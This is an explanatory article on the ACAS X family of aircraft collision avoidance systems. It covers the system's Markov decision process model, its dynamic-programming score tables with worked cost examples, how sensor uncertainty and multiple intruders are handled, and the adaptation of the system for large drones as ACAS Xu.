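# ACAS X collision avoidance for drones: its lookup tables, their neural-network compression, and certification

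## What does ACAS X do, and why was it built to replace TCAS?

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of onboard systems that help aircraft avoid midair collisions. Once a second, the system estimates where nearby aircraft are and how they are moving. It then looks up scores for the available options, including doing nothing, in a precomputed table and recommends the option with the best score. For most of a flight, that option is to do nothing. One member of the family is for airliners, and its designers intend it to succeed TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large aircraft have carried since the 1990s. Other members are for aircraft that TCAS never suited, including drones.

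The *ownship* is the aircraft that carries the collision avoidance system, and the *intruder* is the aircraft it must avoid. An *advisory* is the manoeuvre that the system recommends to a pilot or commands directly, such as a climb at 1,500 feet a minute or a turn at 3 degrees a second. *Clear of conflict*, or COC, is the output that calls for no avoidance manoeuvre. Airline pilots know the phrase as the announcement that ends a TCAS alert, but the ACAS X literature also uses it when no alert has begun.

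A *near mid-air collision*, or NMAC, occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same moment. Engineers score collision avoidance systems on NMACs rather than actual collisions, partly because a simulation can then ignore the shape of each aircraft and treat it as a moving point. The measure is also cautious, since the estimated chance that an NMAC is also a collision is below one in ten, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025).

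### The last layer

Aviation keeps aircraft apart in three layers. The first is strategic separation, which planners set before takeoff, for example by having eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second is tactical separation during the flight, when air traffic controllers issue instructions or, near airfields without a control tower, pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight. The third is collision avoidance, which is most active in the last minute before a possible collision. It operates alongside air traffic control but independently of it, so that a controller's mistake does not disable it.

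The US Congress required large passenger aircraft to carry a collision avoidance system in response to two collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. TCAS was the result, and about 30,000 aircraft worldwide now carry it or an equivalent, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* by Suchy (2024), who manages the TCAS programme at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

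Because the first two layers nearly always work, most aircraft that pass close to each other do so intentionally and safely. The last-minute system therefore has to pick out the rare pair that will collide from the many that only look as if they might.

### How TCAS selects an advisory

TCAS finds other aircraft by sending radio interrogations to their transponders, the units that also answer ground radar. It calculates the distance from the delay of the reply, which usually also contains the altitude. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. TCAS can issue a traffic alert, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, or a resolution advisory, which recommends a vertical manoeuvre but never a turn. Only the resolution advisory is an advisory in the sense defined above.

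TCAS bases its alerts more on time than on distance. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and divides the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. The result, called tau, approximates the seconds until they are closest. A second tau divides the vertical gap by the vertical closing speed. TCAS issues an advisory only when both fall below a threshold, which increases with altitude. According to an FAA booklet on TCAS II, the threshold is 25 seconds between 5,000 and 10,000 ft and 35 seconds above 20,000 ft. Two aircraft closing head-on at 600 knots reach the 25-second threshold when they are a little over four nautical miles apart.

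A time threshold alone is not enough when the closing speed is low. An aircraft closing on another at 20 knots would come within about 850 ft before tau fell to 25 seconds. TCAS therefore also counts the test as met within fixed distances, whatever the closing speed. In the same altitude band, these are 0.55 nautical miles horizontally and 600 ft vertically.

Once an intruder meets both tests, TCAS first computes the results of climbing and descending, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity. It normally chooses the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap at the closest point, but favors not crossing the intruder's altitude if the gap is sufficient without a crossing. It then selects the weakest advisory in that direction that yields the required gap. Katz and colleagues give an example in which the required gap is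 400 feet and the chosen direction is down. The candidates are to limit the climb to 500 feet a minute, to stop climbing, to descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or to descend at 2,500. The first two leave too little room, so TCAS instructs the crew to descend at 1,500. It repeats the calculation every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory as the encounter develops.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that the crews do not both climb into each other's path.

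TCAS has worked well as a safety device. In modelling reported by Katz and colleagues, it cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews comply. Poor safety performance is therefore not the main reason for replacing it.

### Why TCAS needed a successor

One of those reasons is the number of unnecessary alerts. The international definition of an unnecessary, or nuisance, advisory is one that the system issued as specified although there was no risk of collision. Straight-line projection easily produces such advisories. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft a minute and a controller has told its crew to level off 1,000 ft below another aircraft. At 1,250 ft below, with five seconds of climbing left, its vertical tau is 25 seconds. If the horizontal test also passes, the basic rule triggers an advisory even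 though the climb is about to end safely. TCAS has no input for what the pilot or the controller intends. Suchy names these 1,000 ft level-offs as a typical source of nuisance alerts, but adds that the alerts are unnecessary only in hindsight.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) groups by situation the TCAS advisories recorded during more than four years of US monitoring. Just over half came from aircraft flying by sight with a deliberate 500 ft of vertical separation. Airport traffic patterns accounted for another 15%, and approaches to parallel runways for 12%. Nuisance alerts also reduce safety, because pilots who hear many of them trust the next one less, and a crew that obeys one leaves its assigned altitude. The problem grows with traffic, and plans to let aircraft fly closer together would trigger more advisories.

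Engineers repeatedly adjusted the rules to remedy this. For example, Version 7.0 of TCAS added a filter that suppresses advisories when the aircraft will pass well to the side of each other, and a delay that gives a climbing intruder time to level off. But the TCAS logic consists of many if-then statements and hand-set parameters, many of which compensate for sensor error or differences in how pilots respond. Changing one can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in encounters the engineers never considered, so even a small revision needs extensive analysis before a regulator will approve it.

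The collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 illustrates how slow this was. TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed a controller's instruction to descend, and both aircraft descended until they collided. Reversing the second crew's advisory from descend to climb would have prevented the collision, but the logic of the time did not allow a reversal in that geometry. Version 7.1 added a new reversal rule to fix this, along with clearer wording for advisories to reduce vertical speed. Its standard dates from June 2008, almost six years after the accident.

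TCAS was also hard to adapt to other aircraft. Its rules are built for a particular kind of transponder surveillance, with particular errors, and *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) points out that the logic does not easily support new surveillance inputs. Its advisories require an aircraft that can climb at 1,500 feet a minute on demand. A drone that climbs slowly and has to avoid gliders without transponders meets neither condition.

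### What ACAS X changes

In the early 2010s the FAA began to support a different approach, ACAS X, in which engineers write a probabilistic model of an encounter instead of the rules for when to alert. The model allows for intruders that accelerate unpredictably and pilots who respond early or late. Engineers also assign penalties to outcomes, with a very large one for a collision and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then uses dynamic programming to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty for every situation in the model, and stores the results in a table. Avionics manufacturers load that table instead of translating pages of rules into code, and a revision of the logic can reach the aircraft as a new table.

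People still have to use judgement in setting the costs and building the model, and both take work. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning, in which the team alternated between simulating the logic and adjusting it. In simulations of a 2012 prototype for airliners, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the probability of an NMAC was 46% lower than with TCAS, on the risk figures they plot, and that aircraft deliberately kept 500 ft apart received 56% fewer advisories. But the model did not represent approaches to parallel runways, and there the prototype issued over a third more advisories than TCAS.

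The same method can produce logic for different aircraft if it is given a different model and set of manoeuvres, so ACAS X became a family of systems.

| Variant | Aircraft it serves | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large commercial aircraft | Vertical |
| ACAS Xo | Aircraft with Xa, in special operations such as parallel-runway approaches | Vertical |
| ACAS Xu | Large uncrewed aircraft | Vertical and horizontal |
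| ACAS sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | Vertical and horizontal |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and urban air mobility, such as air taxis | Vertical and horizontal |

Xa uses the same set of vertical advisories as TCAS. Xo adds modes to Xa that prevent unwanted alerts near parallel runways or when crews are keeping apart by sight, according to *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The other three variants use gentler climbs and descents, because many of the aircraft they serve cannot manage steeper ones, and compensate with turns. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS performed as designed. Katz and colleagues take the accident as evidence that rotorcraft need their own collision avoidance, which is another motive for Xr.

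ACAS X is replacing TCAS gradually, even on airliners. A European Union regulation (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, but exempts uncrewed aircraft. Because the two systems will operate alongside each other for years, ACAS Xa uses the same coordination messages as TCAS.

### Tables, networks and storage

A lookup table stores answers worked out beforehand. The computer finds the entries that match the present situation and reads off the scores, with almost no calculation. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns inputs into outputs through several layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to a set of examples, which can be the entries of a lookup table.

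The choice between a table and a network matters because the logic has to fit in the aircraft's onboard memory, and avionics computers tend to have far less memory than desktop machines. Tables grow quickly as variables are added. The vertical logic describes an encounter with five variables and the horizontal logic with seven. If each variable took only ten values, the vertical table would need 100,000 entries for every possible advisory and the horizontal table ten million. The vertical table of the 2012 prototype took up about 300 megabytes before compression, and drones rely on turns, which require the larger horizontal table. A network stores only its weights, which can take up a small fraction of that space, but its scores only approximate those in the table.

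## How does dynamic programming turn a model of two aircraft into advisories?

To predict where two aircraft will go, ACAS X weighs each possible future by its probability. TCAS projects their paths in a straight line, which leaves out the unlikely manoeuvres that lead to collisions. Alerting whenever any possible manoeuvre would end in an NMAC would cover those cases but produce far too many alerts. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), a report for the FAA, first proposed the ACAS X approach. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) extended it to advisories that change during an encounter, motion in three dimensions, imperfect sensors and more than one intruder.

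There are more possible futures than particles in the universe, according to a 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues. Dynamic programming avoids listing them all by computing the expected cost of each situation once and reusing the result for every path through that situation.

### The encounter as a Markov decision process

A *Markov decision process* models a decision repeated over time, using states, actions, probabilities of the next state, and costs. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

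The state in Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's vertical model has five variables:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship
- the ownship's vertical rate
- the intruder's vertical rate
- the time until the aircraft are closest horizontally
- the status of the current advisory

The state includes the last variable to satisfy the Markov requirement. A pilot who received a descend advisory two seconds ago may be about to act on it, and a climb advisory now would contradict it. The variable therefore records the active advisory and the seconds left until the pilot responds, which gives 23 possible values.

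The model's actions are the advisories, including clear of conflict (COC). The first advisory in an encounter can be to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. After that, the system can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet a minute, reverse it, or end it. It can also weaken a strengthened advisory. In the basic version of the model, the pilot starts to respond exactly five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one.

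The model represents uncertainty about the future as random accelerations. Each second, an aircraft that is not following an advisory receives a vertical acceleration drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The effects accumulate, so after 20 seconds the standard deviation of the aircraft's altitude around a straight-line projection is about 155 feet, more than the 100-foot vertical threshold for an NMAC.

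The costs express what the designers want to avoid. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used these values in their first model:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| Issuing an alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

Only the ratios between the costs matter. Here one NMAC weighs as much as 100 alerts, so an alert is worth issuing, other costs aside, if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. The negative cost in the last row is a small reward that encourages the system to end an advisory once the danger has passed. The two engineers called their values somewhat arbitrary, and much of the later work on ACAS X went into choosing better ones.

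### Working backwards from the closest approach

The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach because the outcome is certain at that point. A state in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically has a penalty of 1, and every other state has a penalty of 0. One second earlier, the expected penalty of an action is its own penalty plus the probability-weighted average penalty of the states it might lead to. The best action is the one with the lowest total. After the computer has done this for every state one second out, it uses the results to do the same for two seconds out, and so on back to 40 seconds.

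The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, states this rule:

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Jₖ(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s with k seconds left, if the system chooses the best action every second after that. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in each of them.

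Because of that minimum, the calculation accounts for later changes to the advisory. The cost of waiting now includes the option of alerting a second later, and the cost of a descend advisory includes the option of reversing it. TCAS instead projects each manoeuvre as if the advisory would never change.

Many papers on ACAS X use rewards instead of costs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), for example, replaces the minimum in the equation with a maximum and adds a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. The values are then scores, and the highest is best. The *score table* is the lookup table that holds a score for every combination of advisory and discretised encounter state, in which each continuous quantity, such as altitude, takes only a limited number of values. The examples below use costs,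 so the lowest value is best.

### A worked example

A toy version with three altitudes shows the arithmetic. The vertical separation h is 0, 1 or 2. If h is 0 when no time is left, an NMAC occurs and costs 1. Each second the system either alerts or does not:

- Without an alert, h goes down by one with probability 0.25, stays the same with probability 0.5, and goes up by one with probability 0.25. It cannot leave the range, so at 0 a downward move leaves it at 0, and at 2 an upward move leaves it at 2.
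- With an alert, h goes up by one with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays the same. At 2 it always stays.

Unlike in the larger model, each second of the alert adds 0.10 to the cost. The table gives the expected cost of each choice with one and two seconds left.

| Seconds left | h | Cost without an alert | Cost with an alert | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.10 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.35 | Alert |
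| 1 | 1 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 | Alert |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 | No alert |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.2875 | 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.2625 | Alert |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.1375 | 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.125 | Alert |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.025 | 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 | No alert |

The rows for two seconds use the lowest costs from the rows for one second, which are 0.35, 0.10 and 0. With three seconds left, waiting has the lower cost at every altitude. At h = 0, for example, the cost of waiting is 0.75 × 0.2625 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.228, while the cost of alerting is 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.2625 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.259. The best policy is therefore to alert with two seconds left if h is 0 or 1, and no earlier.

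Now raise the cost of an alert to 0.15 per second. With one second left, alerting is still better at h = 0 (0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, against 0.75) and at h = 1 (0.15, against 0.25). With two seconds left, the comparison changes:

- At h = 0, waiting costs 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.3375, and alerting costs 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.3625.
- At h = 1, waiting costs 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.175, and alerting costs 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.1875.

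Waiting is now better in both cases, so the system alerts only in the last second, which raises the risk of an NMAC. Starting at h = 0 with two seconds left, the first policy alerts twice and leaves an NMAC probability of 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The new policy alerts once and leaves a probability of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%. The extra second of alerting therefore lowers the NMAC risk by 12.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if its cost is less than 0.125.

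### The full-size table

The vertical model of Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos works in the same way on a finer grid. It has 21 relative altitudes spaced 100 feet apart, 21 vertical rates for each aircraft, 41 values of time and 23 advisory states, for a total of 8.7 million states. Filling the table took less than a minute on a single processor core.

The calculation relies on two approximations. The bell curve of accelerations allows infinitely many next states, so the engineers replaced it with five cases, one in which neither aircraft accelerates and four in which one of them accelerates up or down. The next state also rarely falls on a grid point, so they divided its probability among the surrounding points, with the largest shares going to the nearest ones. Julian and Kochenderfer made a simpler choice in VerticalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa.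 Each aircraft has its mean acceleration with probability 0.5 and each of two extremes with probability 0.25, which gives nine combinations for the pair. They solved this model of 36 million states in a few minutes.

The resulting logic has some features its designers did not write into it. In the basic model, it never issues a first alert in the last five seconds, because the pilot always takes exactly five seconds to respond and the alert would add a penalty without changing the outcome. Late alerts become worthwhile in a later version, where the pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding in each second after the first advisory, which gives an average delay of five seconds.

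The logic delays alerts when both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude. Random motion will probably carry the intruder above or below the ownship, and an advisory issued too early might point the wrong way and need reversing. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has nothing like it. The logic also sometimes has a climbing aircraft continue up past an intruder above it, because too little time remains to level off and pass below.

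So far the time to closest approach has been a simple countdown, which is correct only if the aircraft fly straight at each other at constant speed. Real aircraft turn, and some pairs never come close at all. Adding the horizontal positions and speeds to the vertical model would cover these cases, but it would produce a table of over a terabyte. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by splitting the problem. Vertical advisories do not affect horizontal motion, so a second, separate calculation can work out the probability that the aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in one second, two seconds, and so on, or not within the next 40. In flight, the system averages the vertical costs over those times:

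J(s, a) = Σ D(k) × Jₖ(v, a)

Here v is the vertical part of the state and D(k) is the probability that k seconds remain. The sum includes one more term for cases where the aircraft do not come close in time. The two tables together take up about 500 megabytes.

In one simulated encounter, this method gave a probability of about 40% that the intruder would not come within 500 feet horizontally in the next 40 seconds. The expected costs were 0.0093 for a descend advisory, 0.0097 for no advisory and 0.0113 for a climb advisory. The system issued the descend advisory, although it was only slightly better than waiting. Three seconds later it reversed the advisory because the intruder had begun to descend faster.

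The split relies on the encounter ending once the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. That is usually true of aircraft that meet head-on, but aircraft on nearly parallel courses can stay that close for many seconds. The engineers therefore repeated the final step of the calculation five times, so that an advisory still has value after the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

The logic that issues turns swaps the roles of the two dimensions, so its table describes the horizontal geometry in detail and reduces the vertical motion to the time left before vertical separation is lost.

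### Looking up an advisory in flight

In flight, the system reads the table once a second. The current state almost never matches a grid point exactly, so the system interpolates each advisory's cost from nearby grid points and chooses the advisory with the lowest cost. It interpolates costs rather than advisories because there is no meaningful halfway point between "climb" and "descend".

In the toy example with an alert cost of 0.10, suppose that h is 1.2 with two seconds left. Because 1.2 is four-fifths of the way from 2 to 1, the values at h = 1 get a weight of 0.8 and those at h = 2 a weight of 0.2. The cost of waiting is then 0.8 × 0.1375 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.115, and the cost of alerting is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12, so the system waits. A simpler nearest-neighbour lookup would use only the values at h = 1, where alerting has the lower cost, and would therefore alert. *Deep Neural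 Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the early ACAS Xu table used the nearest-neighbour method.

#### When the sensors are uncertain

The random accelerations account for uncertainty about how the aircraft will move, but imperfect sensors also make their current state uncertain. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos modelled a TCAS sensor whose bearing measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees. At a distance of four nautical miles, a 10-degree error shifts the intruder's estimated position sideways by about 0.7 nautical miles.

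Tracking software uses a Kalman filter to combine a series of noisy measurements with a model of motion. It passes on a set of possible states, each weighted by how likely it is. For each advisory, the system looks up the cost in every possible state and averages these costs by weight. It then chooses the advisory with the lowest average.

Averaging over the possible states can change the decision. In the toy example with one second left and an alert cost of 0.10, suppose that h is 2 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.3, and 0 with probability 0.2. A system that considered only the most likely state, h = 2, would not alert, because that state is safe. Averaged over all three states, however, the cost of waiting is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.225, and the cost of alerting is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.15, so the system alerts.

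The same averaging handles uncertainty about whether the pilot has decided to comply, which the system cannot sense directly. In the version of the model with random response times, the system starts with the model's probabilities and updates them based on the ownship's vertical rate. If the aircraft stays level after a descend advisory, the system gives more probability to states in which the pilot is not responding, and it takes this into account when choosing the next advisory.

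This method, known as QMDP, is an approximation. The costs in the table come from a model in which the state is always known exactly, so the average accounts for uncertainty now but not for uncertainty a second later. QMDP works poorly when one action would reveal much more than another, because it ignores the value of the information an action would provide. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected this to do little harm, since no advisory does much to improve the view of the intruder. Their simulations support this. Replacing perfect sensors with the noisy one raised the probability of an NMAC only from 0.000061 to 0.000070, although the system had to act more cautiously and the share of encounters with an alert rose from 12% to 20%.

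#### Adjusting the costs in flight

Some requirements are awkward to build into the table. An aircraft near the ground should not receive a descend advisory, but the table has no variable for height above the ground, and adding one with ten values would make it ten times larger. ACAS X handles such cases with *online costs*, fixed adjustments that the system adds to the scores in flight. Designers can use them to tune the advisories without recomputing the table.

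A small online cost can change which option the system chooses. In another encounter that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descend advisory, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb advisory. If the system had added an online cost of 0.002 to descending, issuing no advisory would have had the lowest cost. A very large online cost rules out an advisory.

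Two equipped aircraft use such large costs to coordinate, as Katz and colleagues describe. The aircraft whose transponder has the lower address number chooses first. If it chooses to climb, it sends the message "do not climb", and the other aircraft's system adds a large cost to every advisory to climb and picks the best remaining one.

The table's values do not account for online costs. They are calculated as if the system could choose any advisory in later seconds, so they are inaccurate when a restriction lasts for several seconds. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledged this problem for coordination and judged the effect to be small. In their simulations with noisy sensors, the inaccurate values did much less harm than a lack of coordination. Making the second aircraft choose a compatible advisory reduced the probability of an NMAC to less than a quarter of its value without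 coordination.

#### More than one intruder

The table describes a single intruder. Adding a second would require at least two more variables, for its altitude and vertical rate, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos estimated that this would make the table at least a hundred times larger. The system therefore looks up each intruder separately and combines the results.

One way to combine them is to follow the advisory for the nearest intruder. This can fail when the ownship is between two others. If the nearer intruder is slightly above, the advisory is to descend, towards the aircraft below. ACAS X compares the costs instead of the advisories, a method called *utility fusion*. Suppose that the table gives these costs:

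| | Descend | No advisory | Climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder above | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Intruder below | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Higher of the two | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

For each advisory, the system takes the highest cost across the intruders, then chooses the advisory for which this worst cost is lowest. In this example it chooses to stay level, which neither of the single-intruder advisories would have done. The system could not have found this compromise if the table stored only the best advisory for each state. Julian and colleagues mention an alternative, adding the costs across intruders. The sums here are 0.61, 0.40 and 0.61, so the result is the same. The two methods can differ in other cases because a sum gives weight to several moderate threats, while the worst case considers only the most serious one.

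Both methods are approximations. Each cost assumes that the system will later make the best choices against that intruder alone. The best choices for one intruder may conflict with those for another, so the combined cost can understate the danger.

### What the model leaves out

The computer calculates the score table from probabilities and costs that engineers write down, and the same model always produces the same table. Recorded flights can help the engineers choose the model's settings, such as the size of the random accelerations, but the computer does not derive advisories from those flights. People sometimes describe this process as machine learning. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a university computing centre in Massachusetts, does so, but the term usually means fitting a program to examples, as in training a neural network.

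Reinforcement learning is closer to dynamic programming. It addresses the same kind of decision problem but estimates the scores from repeated simulated trials. With deep neural networks, it can do this without a grid. Katz and colleagues mention work that applies these techniques to collision avoidance, but warn that they are often brittle and need careful tuning.

The table's quality depends on how well the model describes real encounters, and the model is crude. Its aircraft accelerate at random from one second to the next, whereas real pilots level off at assigned altitudes and hold a turn until it is complete. Testing the logic on the same model would mostly confirm that the computer had solved the equation correctly, so engineers test it on simulated encounters from a separate statistical *encounter model* fitted to recorded flights.

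The encounter model has too many variables to use in the optimisation. The one that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used has sixteen just to describe how an encounter begins, including the type of airspace and the category of each aircraft. If each variable took ten values, a table would need ten million billion entries for each advisory. A simulation can still use the model because it follows only one encounter at a time.

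To test how much the crudeness of the head-on model matters, the two engineers computed the logic from it and ran that logic on one million encounters from the more realistic encounter model. The probability of an NMAC was 0.0009, compared with 0.0113 for TCAS, and both systems alerted in about 93% of the encounters. A simple model can therefore produce good logic for situations that it describes poorly, although the excess alerts near parallel runways show that this has limits.

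They also tried to protect the logic against errors in the model. In *robust dynamic programming*, the computer evaluates each action under several models and keeps the highest expected cost. With three models that differed in the size of the random accelerations, the probability of an NMAC fell to 0.0003, while the share of encounters with an alert rose to 96%.

Engineers respond to test results by adjusting the costs used to compute the table. They can try several values for a cost, recompute the table for each, and plot safety against the alert rate. They can then choose the value that gives the fewest alerts at the required level of safety. When Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos raised the cost of an alert from 0.01 to 0.10 in the robust version, the share of encounters with an alert fell from 96% to 83%, but the probability of an NMAC rose about tenfold, to 0.0029.

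Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a larger version of this cycle for the airliner prototype. The team tested each version of the logic on simulated encounters and on radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted. Experts compared the results with those of TCAS and decided what to change next, such as reducing the number of reversals. Engineers then modified the logic and repeated the tests, completing six such runs by 2012. Recorded flights therefore influence the advisories only through the people who choose the model and the costs.

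## How was ACAS Xu designed and standardised for large uncrewed aircraft?

US flight rules rely on a pilot on board to watch for other aircraft and avoid them. Because drones have no pilot on board, their operators have had to use chase planes or ground observers under special waivers, or fly in airspace closed to other traffic, according to EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), the European edition of the ACAS Xu standard. ACAS Xu gives the remote pilot a substitute for looking out of the window. It uses different sensors and manoeuvres from the airliner version and acts earlier in an encounter.

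### What large drones needed that airliners did not

TCAS only has to act at the last moment, because controllers and the crew normally keep an airliner well away from other traffic. A remote pilot needs help both with keeping that distance and with avoiding a collision at the last moment. A *detect-and-avoid* system therefore usually combines collision avoidance with *remain well clear*, which prompts course changes early enough that no collision hazard develops.

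ICAO defines "well clear" only in words, which a pilot can interpret but a computer cannot. RTCA, the organisation that develops US avionics standards, put numbers on it in DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems. Stroeve and Kroon (2025), in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, give the version for en-route flight and intruders that transmit their position or altitude. A drone is no longer well clear if all three of these conditions hold:

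- the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other horizontally at their present speeds and directions
- a modified version of tau, the estimated time to closest approach, is 35 seconds or less
- the aircraft are within 450 ft of each other vertically

The limits for an NMAC are much tighter.

ACAS Xu can use a radar on the drone to track gliders and other aircraft without transponders. The radar must detect an intruder far enough away to leave time for a response. The FAA's draft order *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025) defines two radar classes with features for ACAS Xu. One allows 25 seconds from when the radar detects an intruder to when the drone starts its manoeuvre. The other normally allows 10 seconds and suits drones that respond faster and turn more sharply. At a closing speed of 300 knots, the aircraft come about 2.1 nautical miles closer in 25 seconds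 and 0.8 in 10, so the more agile drone can carry a radar with a shorter range.

Size also constrains the other sensors. The first version of DO-365 took its requirements for interrogating transponders from TCAS, although RTCA had written them for large transport aircraft. The FAA's *Integration of ACAS-X into Sense and Avoid for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) describes research into which antennas would fit within a drone's size, weight and power limits.

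Besides a drone's weaker climb, the designers had to allow for the time it takes the advisory to reach the ground and the remote pilot's command to travel back. In their simulations, Stroeve and Kroon assumed a delay of one second for an automatic response, four for a quick remote pilot, and twelve for one who might consult a controller first. A manufacturer can connect ACAS Xu's outputs to the autopilot, but Riedel (2025) points out in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the ACAS Xu standard does not cover the automatic manoeuvre itself.

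Before ACAS Xu, detect-and-avoid designs either omitted collision avoidance or left it to separate equipment. *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis*, a NASA presentation (Sadler, 2019), distinguishes three classes of system. Class 1 only helps the drone remain well clear of other aircraft, Class 2 adds TCAS II for collision avoidance, and Class 3 is ACAS Xu, which performs both functions itself.

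DO-365 has three levels of well-clear alert: preventive, corrective and warning. ACAS Xu keeps the first two but merges the warning with the collision avoidance advisory, so the remote pilot does not receive two urgent alerts from different systems. A pilot flying under air traffic control discusses a corrective alert with the controller before turning, but once ACAS Xu issues an advisory, the pilot follows it even if it contradicts the controller.

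### From sensor readings to an advisory

ACAS Xu has two main software modules. The surveillance and tracking module estimates where the aircraft are, and the threat resolution module selects the alerts and advisories.

The tracking module first builds a separate track of each intruder from each source. The sources include replies to transponder interrogations, radar measurements, and ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived positions. The module then groups tracks of the same aircraft by identity code or, if there are no codes, by how close together the tracks are. For each intruder, it passes on the track from the best source as a set of weighted possible states.

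Late in development, engineers found that radar tracks often separated from the other tracks of the same intruder when both aircraft were turning or climbing, according to committee meeting minutes (RTCA, 2020). The software could then treat one aircraft as two. The engineers' fixes included assigning more uncertainty to the radar measurements and preventing the tracks from separating while the radar track restarted.

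ADS-B reports are usually more precise than bearings from transponder replies, but an attacker could broadcast false ones. ACAS Xu therefore bases an advisory on ADS-B reports only after transponder replies or the drone's own radar have confirmed them.

The threat resolution module uses separate tables for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. The vertical logic has the same five kinds of variable as the airliner logic. The horizontal logic has seven:

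- the distance to the intruder
- the intruder's bearing from the ownship
- the angle between the two aircraft's headings
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the previous advisory
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation

The module can issue a vertical advisory, a horizontal advisory, or both at once, depending on the situation. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project* calls the combination a "blended" advisory. For a turn, the pilot receives a target track angle, which is the direction over the ground that the aircraft should turn to follow.

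Engineers kept adjusting this logic until shortly before publication. One late change halved the number of target angle updates with no loss of safety in their analysis. Another adjusted the online costs for a drone with one aircraft above it and another below.

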